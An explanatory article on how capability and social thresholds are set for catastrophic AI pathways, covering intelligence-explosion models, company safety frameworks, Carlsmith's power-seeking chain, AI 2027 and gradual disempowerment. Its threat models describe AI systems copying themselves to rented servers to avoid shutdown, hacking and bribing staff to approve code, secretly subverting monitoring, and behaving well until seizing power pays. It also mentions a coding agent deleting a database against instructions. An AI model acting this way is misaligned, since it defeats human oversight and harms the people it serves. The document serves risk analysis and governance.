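# Capability and social thresholds for catastrophic AI pathways

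## What a threshold is and where thresholds are used

In work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), a threshold is a level of some quantity at which somebody judges that a route to very large harm opens. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) proposes a precise threshold, above which AI progress accelerates without extra computers or human researchers. It is crossed once each doubling of research effort on AI more than doubles AI's own contribution to that research. Below that level, growth slows because each round of progress contributes less than the next round requires.

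The loop behind this claim has two halves, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes in plain terms. Better AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, splits "better" into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the research output from one unit of computing on tasks AI can already do. Each has a rate of return:

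$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_{\text{capability}} = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

Here β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find, λ discounts for researchers who duplicate one another's work, η and μ measure how strongly efficiency and capability respond to advances in AI technology, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Both returns must exceed one. Efficiency alone is not enough because the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress, and capability alone is not enough because a fixed stock of computing has to cover more and more tasks. Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 and efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceed one in 49% of the simulations, so although the threshold is sharp, nobody can yet tell whether the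 world is above or below it.

Few thresholds are this exact. AI companies write looser ones into their safety policies, and legislators and designers of crisis exercises set their own. These thresholds concern pathways to catastrophe that include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and economic displacement. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, stop or contain AI systems. Economic displacement means that AI does so much of the work that people lose jobs, wages and eventually influence.

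### The terms

Faster research could cause harm indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) raises the concern that systems which improve themselves rapidly could leave too little time to deal with other risks and could outpace the institutions that govern them. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) A *catastrophic pathway* is a chain of events like this one, leading from an AI capability or use to very large, hard-to-reverse harm. A *threat model* is a written account of such a pathway that sets out who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and what each step requires.

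In one pathway, an AI system copies itself onto rented servers so that its developer cannot switch it off. The threat model would list the steps the system must take, which are to obtain its own files, open an account with a cloud company, pay the bill and stay unnoticed. A *capability threshold* is the level of AI ability at which people judge the pathway possible unless someone adds safeguards. Here it might be the ability to complete all of those steps in sequence without help. A *social threshold* is the level of some economic or social condition at which people judge the pathway possible, such as the share of firms that let AI systems act online unsupervised.

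A threshold needs an *indicator*, a measurable quantity that shows whether the level has been reached. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave two models tasks relevant to self-copying. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were less consistent. Scores on such tasks can serve as an indicator. Another possible indicator is the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR tracks. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

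An *early-warning threshold* is set below the dangerous level to leave time to act. How far below depends on how fast capabilities grow. METR's time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a new safeguard takes a year to build, the warning has to come when the horizon is between an eighth and a third of the dangerous level. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes thresholds as either early warnings or red lines.

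Finally, a *risk threshold* is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. It presupposes agreement on the harm, but definitions of "catastrophic" vary widely. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, counts an event as catastrophic if it causes at least 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, reserves the word for risks that affect roughly a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. Two analysts with the same beliefs about AI could therefore set very different thresholds if they used different definitions.

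### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sorts thresholds in use or under discussion by the quantity they refer to.

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can count these operations and can forecast them before training starts. But the count is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms make it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing, and many large models are harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computing when it runs, which a training count doesn't include. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter to select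 models for closer examination.

Risk thresholds are at the other extreme because they refer to the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the standard examples. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Those figures are based on long records of aircraft and reactor failures. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so an estimate of the risk may be little more than the opinion of whoever made it. A company that must stay under a fixed number also has a reason to estimate low.

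Capability thresholds fall in between. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Evaluators can test for this capability, and it is more directly related to the harm than a count of operations is. But the test doesn't cover who has access to the system, what else they would need, or how well society could respond. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They argue that capability thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible, and that safeguards become hard to justify or calibrate when they are no longer tied to a concrete accident.

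Outcome thresholds are meant to repair the omission by starting from the outcomes to be prevented. The Forum gives Meta's policy as an example. Meta names outcomes it will not tolerate, describes threat scenarios that would produce them, and asks whether a given model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy of this type whose stated outcomes involve cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The method focuses on real pathways to harm but misses any harm for which nobody wrote a scenario.

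Capability thresholds were the most common kind in company policies when the Forum published its brief in February 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues found the same in April 2026. A company that relies on capability thresholds can still use other kinds. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, then work out the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and base its day-to-day decisions mainly on that capability threshold.

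### What happens at the threshold

A threshold can mark a level at which something in the world changes abruptly. It can also be a convenient point on a smooth curve, like the British register's 1,000 deaths, since nobody thinks an event that kills 990 people differs in kind from one that kills 1,000. Or it can trigger a decision. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure, in which the developer assesses a model more closely and adds safeguards if the model shows a given capability.

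An invented example shows that the second and third hardly require a discontinuity. In it, capability has a score *c*, and the yearly probability of catastrophe without safeguards doubles with every point, so that $P(c) = 0.01\% \times 2^{c}$. The comparison is a world in which the risk jumps.

| Capability score | Yearly risk, smooth curve | Yearly risk, curve with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
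| 2 | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.64% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 1.28% | 20% |
| 8 | 2.56% | 20% |

On the smooth curve, a government that will accept a 1% yearly risk must act at a score of about 6.6. The risk doesn't jump at that score, rising only from 0.97% at 6.6 to 1.04% at 6.7. The threshold is still a good trigger, because safeguards have to start at some score. If scores rise one point every six months and safeguards take a year to build, the early warning should come two points lower, at about 4.6, where the risk is 0.25%. A stricter government that will accept only a 0.1% risk must act at about 3.3.

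With the jump, both governments pick the same score, just below 7, and so does anyone whose tolerated risk lies between 0.1% and 20%. Any published threshold can be tested by changing the tolerated risk and seeing whether the threshold moves. If it does, the threshold depends on a choice about risk as well as a belief about AI, and people who disagree about it may actually disagree about how much risk to accept. The test requires a curve relating risk to capability, which nobody has measured for AI. Grey and Segerie draw several possible curves in which risk rises with capability, but label them as illustrative only.

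Tadepalli's threshold is one of the better candidates for a real discontinuity, but even this break is less abrupt than it sounds. In the model, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate of AI technology by about 5% when efficiency returns are 1.07, and lowers it by about 5% when they are 0.93. Someone living through either case would struggle for a long time to tell which one it was. The long-run outcomes differ because, when returns are above one, AI technology in the model reaches infinity in finite time.

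In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can run away to infinity only if the time each trip around the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, which Ord thinks is a hard condition to meet. Tadepalli's equations assume that it is met, because they let every improvement feed back at once, with no delay for training or testing the next system. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which could still be too fast for a regulator to keep up with.

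### Why ability is seldom enough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for a loss-of-control scenario: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. Without that opportunity, as in a sealed laboratory, an AI system that could copy itself onto rented servers does no harm. Capabilities and propensity are properties of the system, but opportunity depends on what people have done, such as connecting the system to a power grid or letting it move money without approval.

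Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, call the combination of ability, access and permissions a "state of vulnerability". They compare it to a bomb that needs only a spark once the explosives, wiring and suitable air are in place. For AI, the spark would be a malfunction, either misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend) or an ordinary fault. Stix and colleagues expect competition and profit to push society into this state, and conclude that it will probably lead to a loss of control sooner or later, because nobody can guarantee that a malfunction will never happen. Whether a malfunction is probable, rather than just possible, depends on how likely it is each year and how long the state lasts. At a constant 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance of a malfunction would take almost 700 years to reach 50%; at 10% a year, it would take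 less than seven. The International AI Safety Report notes that other experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it leads to a loss of control.

Economic displacement also depends on both a capability and a social condition. A model that can do an accountant's work displaces no accountants until firms adopt it, and whether the displacement then becomes a catastrophe depends on how quickly people find other work and who supports them in the meantime. Some pathways depend almost entirely on the social condition. The International AI Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. The passive kind can happen even if no system is hostile or malfunctioning. Self-accelerating research depends mostly on capability, because its main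 social condition is that companies use AI in their own research, which they already do.

### Who sets thresholds, and for what

Companies and legislators set thresholds to settle decisions in advance. Koessler and colleagues argue that this helps because a company with a finished product and a waiting market has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. A *safety framework* is an AI company's published policy that states its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, and more than a dozen had published frameworks by June 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

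Economists use models to work out what follows from a given path of AI progress. Some thresholds come out of the mathematics, as Tadepalli's does. Another appears in a model by Korinek and Suh, summarised in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Other models produce a smooth range of results, and the reader has to decide where danger begins. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) turns paths of AI capability into paths for output, wages, unemployment and the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers). In its most extreme scenario, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030, output is 32% larger and unemployment is almost 12%. The model does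 not settle whether 12% unemployment is a hard recession or the start of a catastrophic pathway, because that is a question about society. Anthropic, the AI company whose institute published the study, also offers *What will our economic future look like?*, a tool in which readers enter their own predictions about AI and see the economy they imply.

Scenario writers and designers of tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, use thresholds to decide when an event may happen. For example, a loss-of-control event might be possible only after AI capability and public dependence on AI have both passed set levels. The purpose is to rehearse decisions or to find steps that a threat model overlooked. A designer may set the levels low so that the crisis happens early in the exercise. This is sensible for a rehearsal, but the date on which the event becomes possible in the game is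 not evidence of when it would become possible in reality.

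## Choosing the threat model behind the threshold

An exercise needs a reason for the levels at which it makes loss of control possible, and a threat model can supply one. Some published threat models require an AI system that can outmanoeuvre its developers, while others require only machines that do ordinary work more cheaply than people.

### From an outcome to a list of conditions

Choosing a threat model starts with the outcome. Engineers who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in complex systems, first name the losses they want to prevent and then look for states of the system that could lead to them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. Its survey of the literature shows that researchers disagree about whether loss of control counts as such a loss.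 The more common view is that it is a dangerous state that may lead to a harm such as mass death. Others consider it a harm in itself.

The threshold depends on which outcome it is meant to prevent. If that outcome is loss of control itself, the threat model can end at the point where an AI system can evade shutdown. If it is extinction, the threat model must also cover how the system would kill people. Those further steps require more capability and leave more chances to intervene.

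*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk as a chain of a hazard (a potential source of harm, often an AI capability), an event and a consequence. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people at nearly everything. It creates bioweapons and builds drones (the event), and the consequence is human extinction. For gradual loss of control, AI systems with general capabilities displace human labour, and people lose their autonomy.

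Three boxes leave out most of the conditions, so Chin expands them into flowcharts. In the gradual case, capable AI leads to widespread use, widespread use pushes people out of viable jobs, and people without jobs cannot afford to survive. Writing out the steps shows that the last one holds only if nobody supports the people who lost their jobs.

The final step is to ask what each link requires of the AI and of society. The *Playbook* by Stix and colleagues quotes a scenario by Shah and colleagues in which an AI coding system hacks into other computers to run copies of itself. The copies steal billions of dollars, and the money goes to bribing people to approve whatever code the system submits. The conditions in this table are illustrative and do not come from the scenario.

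| Link | What the AI must be able to do | What must be true of society |
|---|---|---|
| It runs copies of itself on other computers | Break into defended networks without alerting its overseers | The developer gives it network access and watches its traffic loosely |
| The copies steal billions | Defeat the security of large financial firms | Banks cannot freeze or reverse the transfers in time |
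| It bribes people to approve its code | Find the right employees and win them over | One person's approval is enough, and employees don't report the offer |

This route works only if all the conditions hold at once. It would be blocked if the model couldn't hack, or if banks could reverse any transfer within a day. The system might still find another source of money, so a threshold based on a single scenario covers only that scenario.

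### Carlsmith's chain for power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for AI catastrophe into six conditions and gave each a probability of holding by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that base those plans on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. The worry is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with the wrong goal has a reason to acquire power and to resist anyone who tries to take it back.

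Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold. The right-hand column shows how likely catastrophe becomes once a given condition is known to hold. It is the product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the remaining conditions.

| Condition | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | Chance of catastrophe once it holds |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 8% |
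| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 10% |
| Systems that never seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive anyway | 40% | 25% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do serious damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 38% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 95% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 100% |

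Before any condition is known to hold, the chance is the product of all six:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

On these figures, the arrival of the capability raises the chance of catastrophe only from 5% to 8%, whereas learning that safe systems are much harder to build raises it from 10% to 25%. A trillion-dollar incident would be a far stronger signal than any capability test, but it would come very late. An 8% chance of permanent disempowerment is still much more than most people would accept, so a threshold at the first condition is defensible, though crossing it would not mean that catastrophe is likely.

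The numbers are one person's rough judgements about loosely defined claims, and the overall estimate is sensitive to each of them. For example, doubling the 40% probability that correction fails doubles the estimate. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10%.

The structure of Carlsmith's argument has aged better than its figures, partly because it shows how much the required capability depends on society. Carlsmith lists ways a system might gain power, including hacking, buying or stealing computing power, making money, taking over automated factories, and paying or threatening people. Success at hacking depends on how the system fares against the defences of its time. A factory or power grid that already runs without people is easier to take over than one that needs workers. The capability threshold on this route therefore rises as defences improve and falls as automation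 spreads.

The social threshold depends mostly on whether people correct failures. Carlsmith expects smaller failures first, such as AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and thinks people might respond with recalls, new laws or bans. Nuclear accidents prompted a similar reaction against nuclear power in the United States. Correction could still fail if capabilities rise too fast for anyone to learn from the failures, or if safer systems cost more and competitors refuse to pay for them. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years after deployment, until seeking power is worth the risk of being caught.

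Some links are easier to check than others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as a list of more specific claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Evaluators can test a model for this knowledge, but nobody has a comparable test for how "strong" an incentive is.

### AI 2027 and its milestones

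Carlsmith's chain can run slowly, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that depends heavily on speed. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own AI research. The first big milestone is a "superhuman coder", which co-author Eli Lifland described on the Lawfare podcast as a system as good as the best human coder but much faster and cheaper. The next milestones are systems that replace the company's AI researchers, and then superintelligence. In the story, these milestones fall within months of one another in 2027 because of the feedback loop that Tadepalli models.

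In *AI 2027*, oversight breaks down before the last milestone. OpenBrain becomes a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of sidelined humans, and a model called Agent-4 secretly subverts the monitoring while it prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. The story then has two endings. In one, the company presses on, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. In the other, the company slows down and switches to models whose reasoning its staff can follow, and humanity survives.

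Both endings start from the same level of capability, so they differ because of a social condition. The outcome depends on whether the people in charge, who are racing against China, stop when they see evidence that Agent-4 has goals of its own.

On this route, the AI needs biological weapons only at the end, when nobody is left who could restrain it. A threshold on weapon-making would trigger too late to help, so the threshold has to be set at automated AI research. Chin puts the safeguards for sudden loss of control at the same point and suggests halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Chin also notes that arguments for sudden takeover rarely include the physical steps. In these arguments, catastrophe follows from the existence of a misaligned superintelligence, which is another reason to set the threshold before one exists.

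The scenario's authors present it as exploratory, and a detailed story is always less likely than the broad claim it illustrates. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the basis for the scenario's dates, carries a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The authors later moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The later dates keep the milestones in the same order but give governments more time to prepare.

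### Slow routes: accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. Her alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh groups Carlsmith with the decisive view, but the fit is slightly awkward because his chain allows for many separate failures of growing severity, and he says he is less focused than other writers on very rapid progress.

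The accumulative chain begins with harms that most researchers treat as ordinary social problems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which AI assistants manipulate their users, attacks on digital systems multiply, surveillance erodes trust, the economy becomes unstable, and people lose rights. Because markets, governments and public trust depend on one another, damage to one spreads to the rest. Eventually a modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off a cascade.

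The capabilities required are persuasion, disinformation, hacking, surveillance and the replacement of some workers. AI systems already have these to some degree, and none of them requires superintelligence. The social condition is harder to meet, since institutions must have become so fragile that the failure of one brings down others.

That makes the threshold hard to state. Kasirzadeh writes of risks that cross "critical thresholds" but doesn't set any, and recommends combining risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring. Part of the difficulty is that collapse depends on both how fragile a society is and how large the shock is. A more fragile society collapses under a smaller shock, so a level of fragility means little until someone also specifies the shock.

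As a small historical parallel, Chin cites the crash of 6 May 2010, when a large sell order set off automated selling on American stock markets that erased almost $1 trillion of value. Automated trading had spread over years, but the crash took only minutes, and prices rebounded within half an hour. The episode supports the idea that slow adoption can end in a sudden failure, but it does not support the claim that the failure would be permanent.

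### Slow routes: gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a pathway with no trigger and possibly no crash. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. If AI takes over the work, the systems no longer need people. Deliberate steering also weakens, because a strike or boycott loses its force when the other side can do without the people taking part.

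Firms pay people to work, and people spend that income on what firms produce. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, so firms mostly produce what people want. When AI does the work, a smaller share of the money reaches people, and firms have less reason to produce what they want. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI. A firm that insists on human oversight will be slower than its rivals, AI labour can be copied cheaply, and employers face minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for AI. The process can start before AI takes a job, because people stop training for jobs they expect it to take.

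The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but lose their say in what the economy produces. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford some necessities.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always depended on people to survive, and an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them, which put a rough limit on how destructive an ideology could be. If AI systems also create, select and spread ideas, a harmful one no longer needs healthy human communities to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later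 models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in unrelated models. The harm was small, but AI systems had helped a cultural pattern persist.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, credit this need with much of the growth of public education and political rights. A state has less reason to listen to its citizens if it relies on taxes from AI companies, and less reason to fear them if AI runs its security forces.

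There is little direct evidence for this central claim because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on human participation. Retired people are a partial counterexample, since they do no paid work but keep their pensions and political influence in many democracies. But they live among people who do work, and a state that mistreated them would have to answer to those people too.

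This route requires AI that can do most human work, including management and decision-making, at lower cost. The AI doesn't need goals of its own. The social requirement is that competition forces adoption and that people fail to hold on to influence by other means.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts the second half of that requirement. In a "mechanism-based" critique, Jedlička looks for recurring social processes that the gradual scenarios leave out and that could redirect them. Jedlička mainly objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, include only feedback that makes things worse. When people see a threat, they organise against it, and their resistance changes how the technology spreads.

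Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička expects displaced workers to be harder to ignore this time because many of them are skilled professionals who know how to organise. He can imagine politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a movement that wants to stop it.

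Jedlička also objects to the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI rules and stronger social insurance than the United States, and the Chinese state controls deployment directly. Disempowerment that is "global and permanent" would have to overcome all of these arrangements.

His own proposal is the "social singularity", an abrupt change in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology exists. Crossing this threshold could close a pathway to catastrophe as easily as open one. If enough people come to believe that superintelligence is near, they might force governments to stop its development, and so prevent what they predicted, or they might start a violent conflict.

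A defender of the gradual scenarios can reply that Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them, and that those who hold out would lose to those who don't. A better reply is that the writers' strike had force because studios needed scripts, and people would lose that leverage if nobody needed their work. Even when employers still relied on human labour, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, as Jedlička concedes.

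Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves does not guarantee future success. These concessions help the defence, because a threat model has to show only that a route is possible, and the critique does not rule this one out.

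The critique is stronger on uneven adoption. A claim about all of humanity fails if even one large region keeps its people in charge and can defend itself. Anyone defending the claim must also argue that regions that adopt AI fully would outcompete or dominate the rest, which needs separate evidence.

Much of the remaining dispute is about timing. It suggests that this pathway requires people to lose their leverage before they organise, a condition neither side states in quite this form. If mass unemployment arrives while people still do half of all the work, they can strike, and governments still need their taxes. But if wages first grow and then collapse, as in the Korinek and Suh model on which Kulveit and colleagues draw, people might have little reason to protest until employers and governments had little need for their work or taxes.

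### Sorting outcomes by cost

The outcomes in these threat models range from a bank theft to extinction. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to put such outcomes on one scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control from laws and international reports. Only 12 of the 40 gave enough detail to estimate what the outcome would cost.

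Stix and colleagues want to measure severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They use economic cost as a stand-in for both, and sort scenarios into three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion and are easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can eventually contain. "Strict loss of control" covers permanent harm to everyone, such as extinction.

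The lower cut-off comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion ($1.4 billion adjusted for inflation). At the top, Stix and colleagues price human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a $600 trillion estimate by the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000.

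| Outcome in the scenario | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| An AI system hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year |
| AI grid managers cause long blackouts | $2.3 trillion |
| Military AI sets off a conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion |
| A cyber-defence AI locks out human administrators | $13.3 trillion |
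| An engineered pandemic does as much damage as COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| People must shut down an automated economy that they can no longer steer | $16.7 trillion |
| An engineered pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion |
| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion |

The extinction scenarios count as strict loss of control and the other eight as bounded. None counts as a deviation, and Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for small events. But people who write about catastrophe have little reason to describe minor mishaps. The two scenarios with the lowest estimated costs are also close to the threshold for a deviation. The estimate for the email scenario assumes that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder rises by one percentage point. If it rose by a fifth of a point, the cost would be about $1.3 billion and the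 scenario would be a deviation.

The cut-off is still useful for excluding everyday failures, such as the coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. Above the cut-off, the scale is crude, because bounded loss of control covers costs that differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. The scale also uses one dollar figure to measure both severity and persistence, so it can't distinguish a brief disaster from a milder harm that never ends if their total costs are equal.

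This method handles two of the threat models badly. The four extinction entries include Carlsmith, although his chain ends in disempowerment. He names extinction as one way for an AI system to achieve that, and says that its main route to power could also be peaceful, such as selling useful goods and services. Gradual disempowerment is missing because Stix and colleagues judged it too uncertain for their method. A scale based on losses would measure it poorly anyway, because relative disempowerment could come with rapid economic growth, and the scale would record it as a gain.

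### What each threat model requires

| Threat model | Capability it needs | Social condition it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI (Carlsmith) | Beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what power is good for | Strong incentives to deploy, and failure to correct the problem after early incidents |
| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Automates coding, then AI research, then surpasses people generally | A race that stops developers from slowing down, and very few effective overseers |
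| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Manipulation, hacking, surveillance and some job replacement | Institutions so weak and interdependent that a modest shock topples them |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Does most human work, including decisions, more cheaply than people | Competition forces adoption, and people lose leverage before they organise |
| Grid and cyber-defence failures (scenarios in Stix and colleagues) | Runs one complex system better than its human operators do | Operators let the AI act alone and have no quick way to remove it |

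The threat models differ most clearly in how capable AI must be to cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the danger begins when AI systems outperform the best researchers. Kasirzadeh thinks it can build up from much weaker tools, so a society could pass the dangerous point without any AI company reaching a capability threshold.

They also disagree about whether the AI needs goals of its own. Carlsmith's pathway no longer leads to catastrophe if developers learn to build systems that never seek unintended power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough, because obedient systems would still replace people. The grid manager in the table does not seek power either, and it causes blackouts because it is trying to balance supply and demand.

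The warning signs differ between pathways and can be opposites. On Carlsmith's pathway, people may get visible incidents to learn from. On Kasirzadeh's, the sign is mounting damage to institutions. Under relative disempowerment, the economy booms and most people may feel better off, while the share of income that goes to workers falls. An observer who watched only for accidents and crises would miss this decline.

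These differences determine where a threshold could help. A limit on automated AI research could interrupt the events of *AI 2027* while developers still have control. It might do nothing about gradual disempowerment, which needs no sudden jump in capability and could proceed with models that companies already sell. Chin sees little scope for limiting capability in that scenario because people want AI that is good at many tasks. Chin focuses instead on how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

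## Turning a threat model into a capability threshold

A threat model lists the abilities that a pathway requires but not the level at which each becomes too dangerous. Any system that can write code has some small chance of breaking out of its developer's network, and the chance grows as the system improves. Somebody has to decide at what level of ability that chance becomes unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues start with the risk that people are willing to accept and work back to the level of ability that would push the risk past that limit.

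### Working back from a tolerated risk

A company that follows the method of Koessler and colleagues first chooses a type of harm and the highest probability of that harm it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which maps how risk factors could lead to the harm. It uses the model to work out the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That capability becomes the threshold, and the company adds the safeguards when a system reaches it. Other industries seldom use a risk limit indirectly like this, because they can estimate the risk of a plant or an aircraft and compare it with the limit. Koessler and colleagues mention one exception, the American nuclear regulators, who use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

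The numbers in this example are invented. A developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its AI system escapes control and does catastrophic damage. It believes that the system makes a dangerous attempt with probability 1 in 100 a year, and that its safeguards miss such an attempt 1 time in 10. If *T* is the tolerated risk, *a* the chance of an attempt, *m* the chance that the safeguards miss it and *s* the chance that a missed attempt succeeds, then

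$$a \times m \times s \le T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \le \frac{T}{a \times m} = \frac{0.0001}{0.01 \times 0.1} = 10\%$$

The capability threshold is therefore the level of ability at which the system would succeed in one in ten attempts that the safeguards miss. Evaluators could test for this level by running the system against a copy of the developer's network and counting how often it succeeds. The threshold depends heavily on the chance of an attempt.

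| Chance of an attempt in a year | Highest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100%, so the limit never binds |

If attempts were as rare as 1 in 1,000, even a system certain to succeed would stay within the tolerated risk, so the developer would need no capability threshold for this route. But the chance of an attempt depends on the system's inclinations, which are probably what the developer knows least about.

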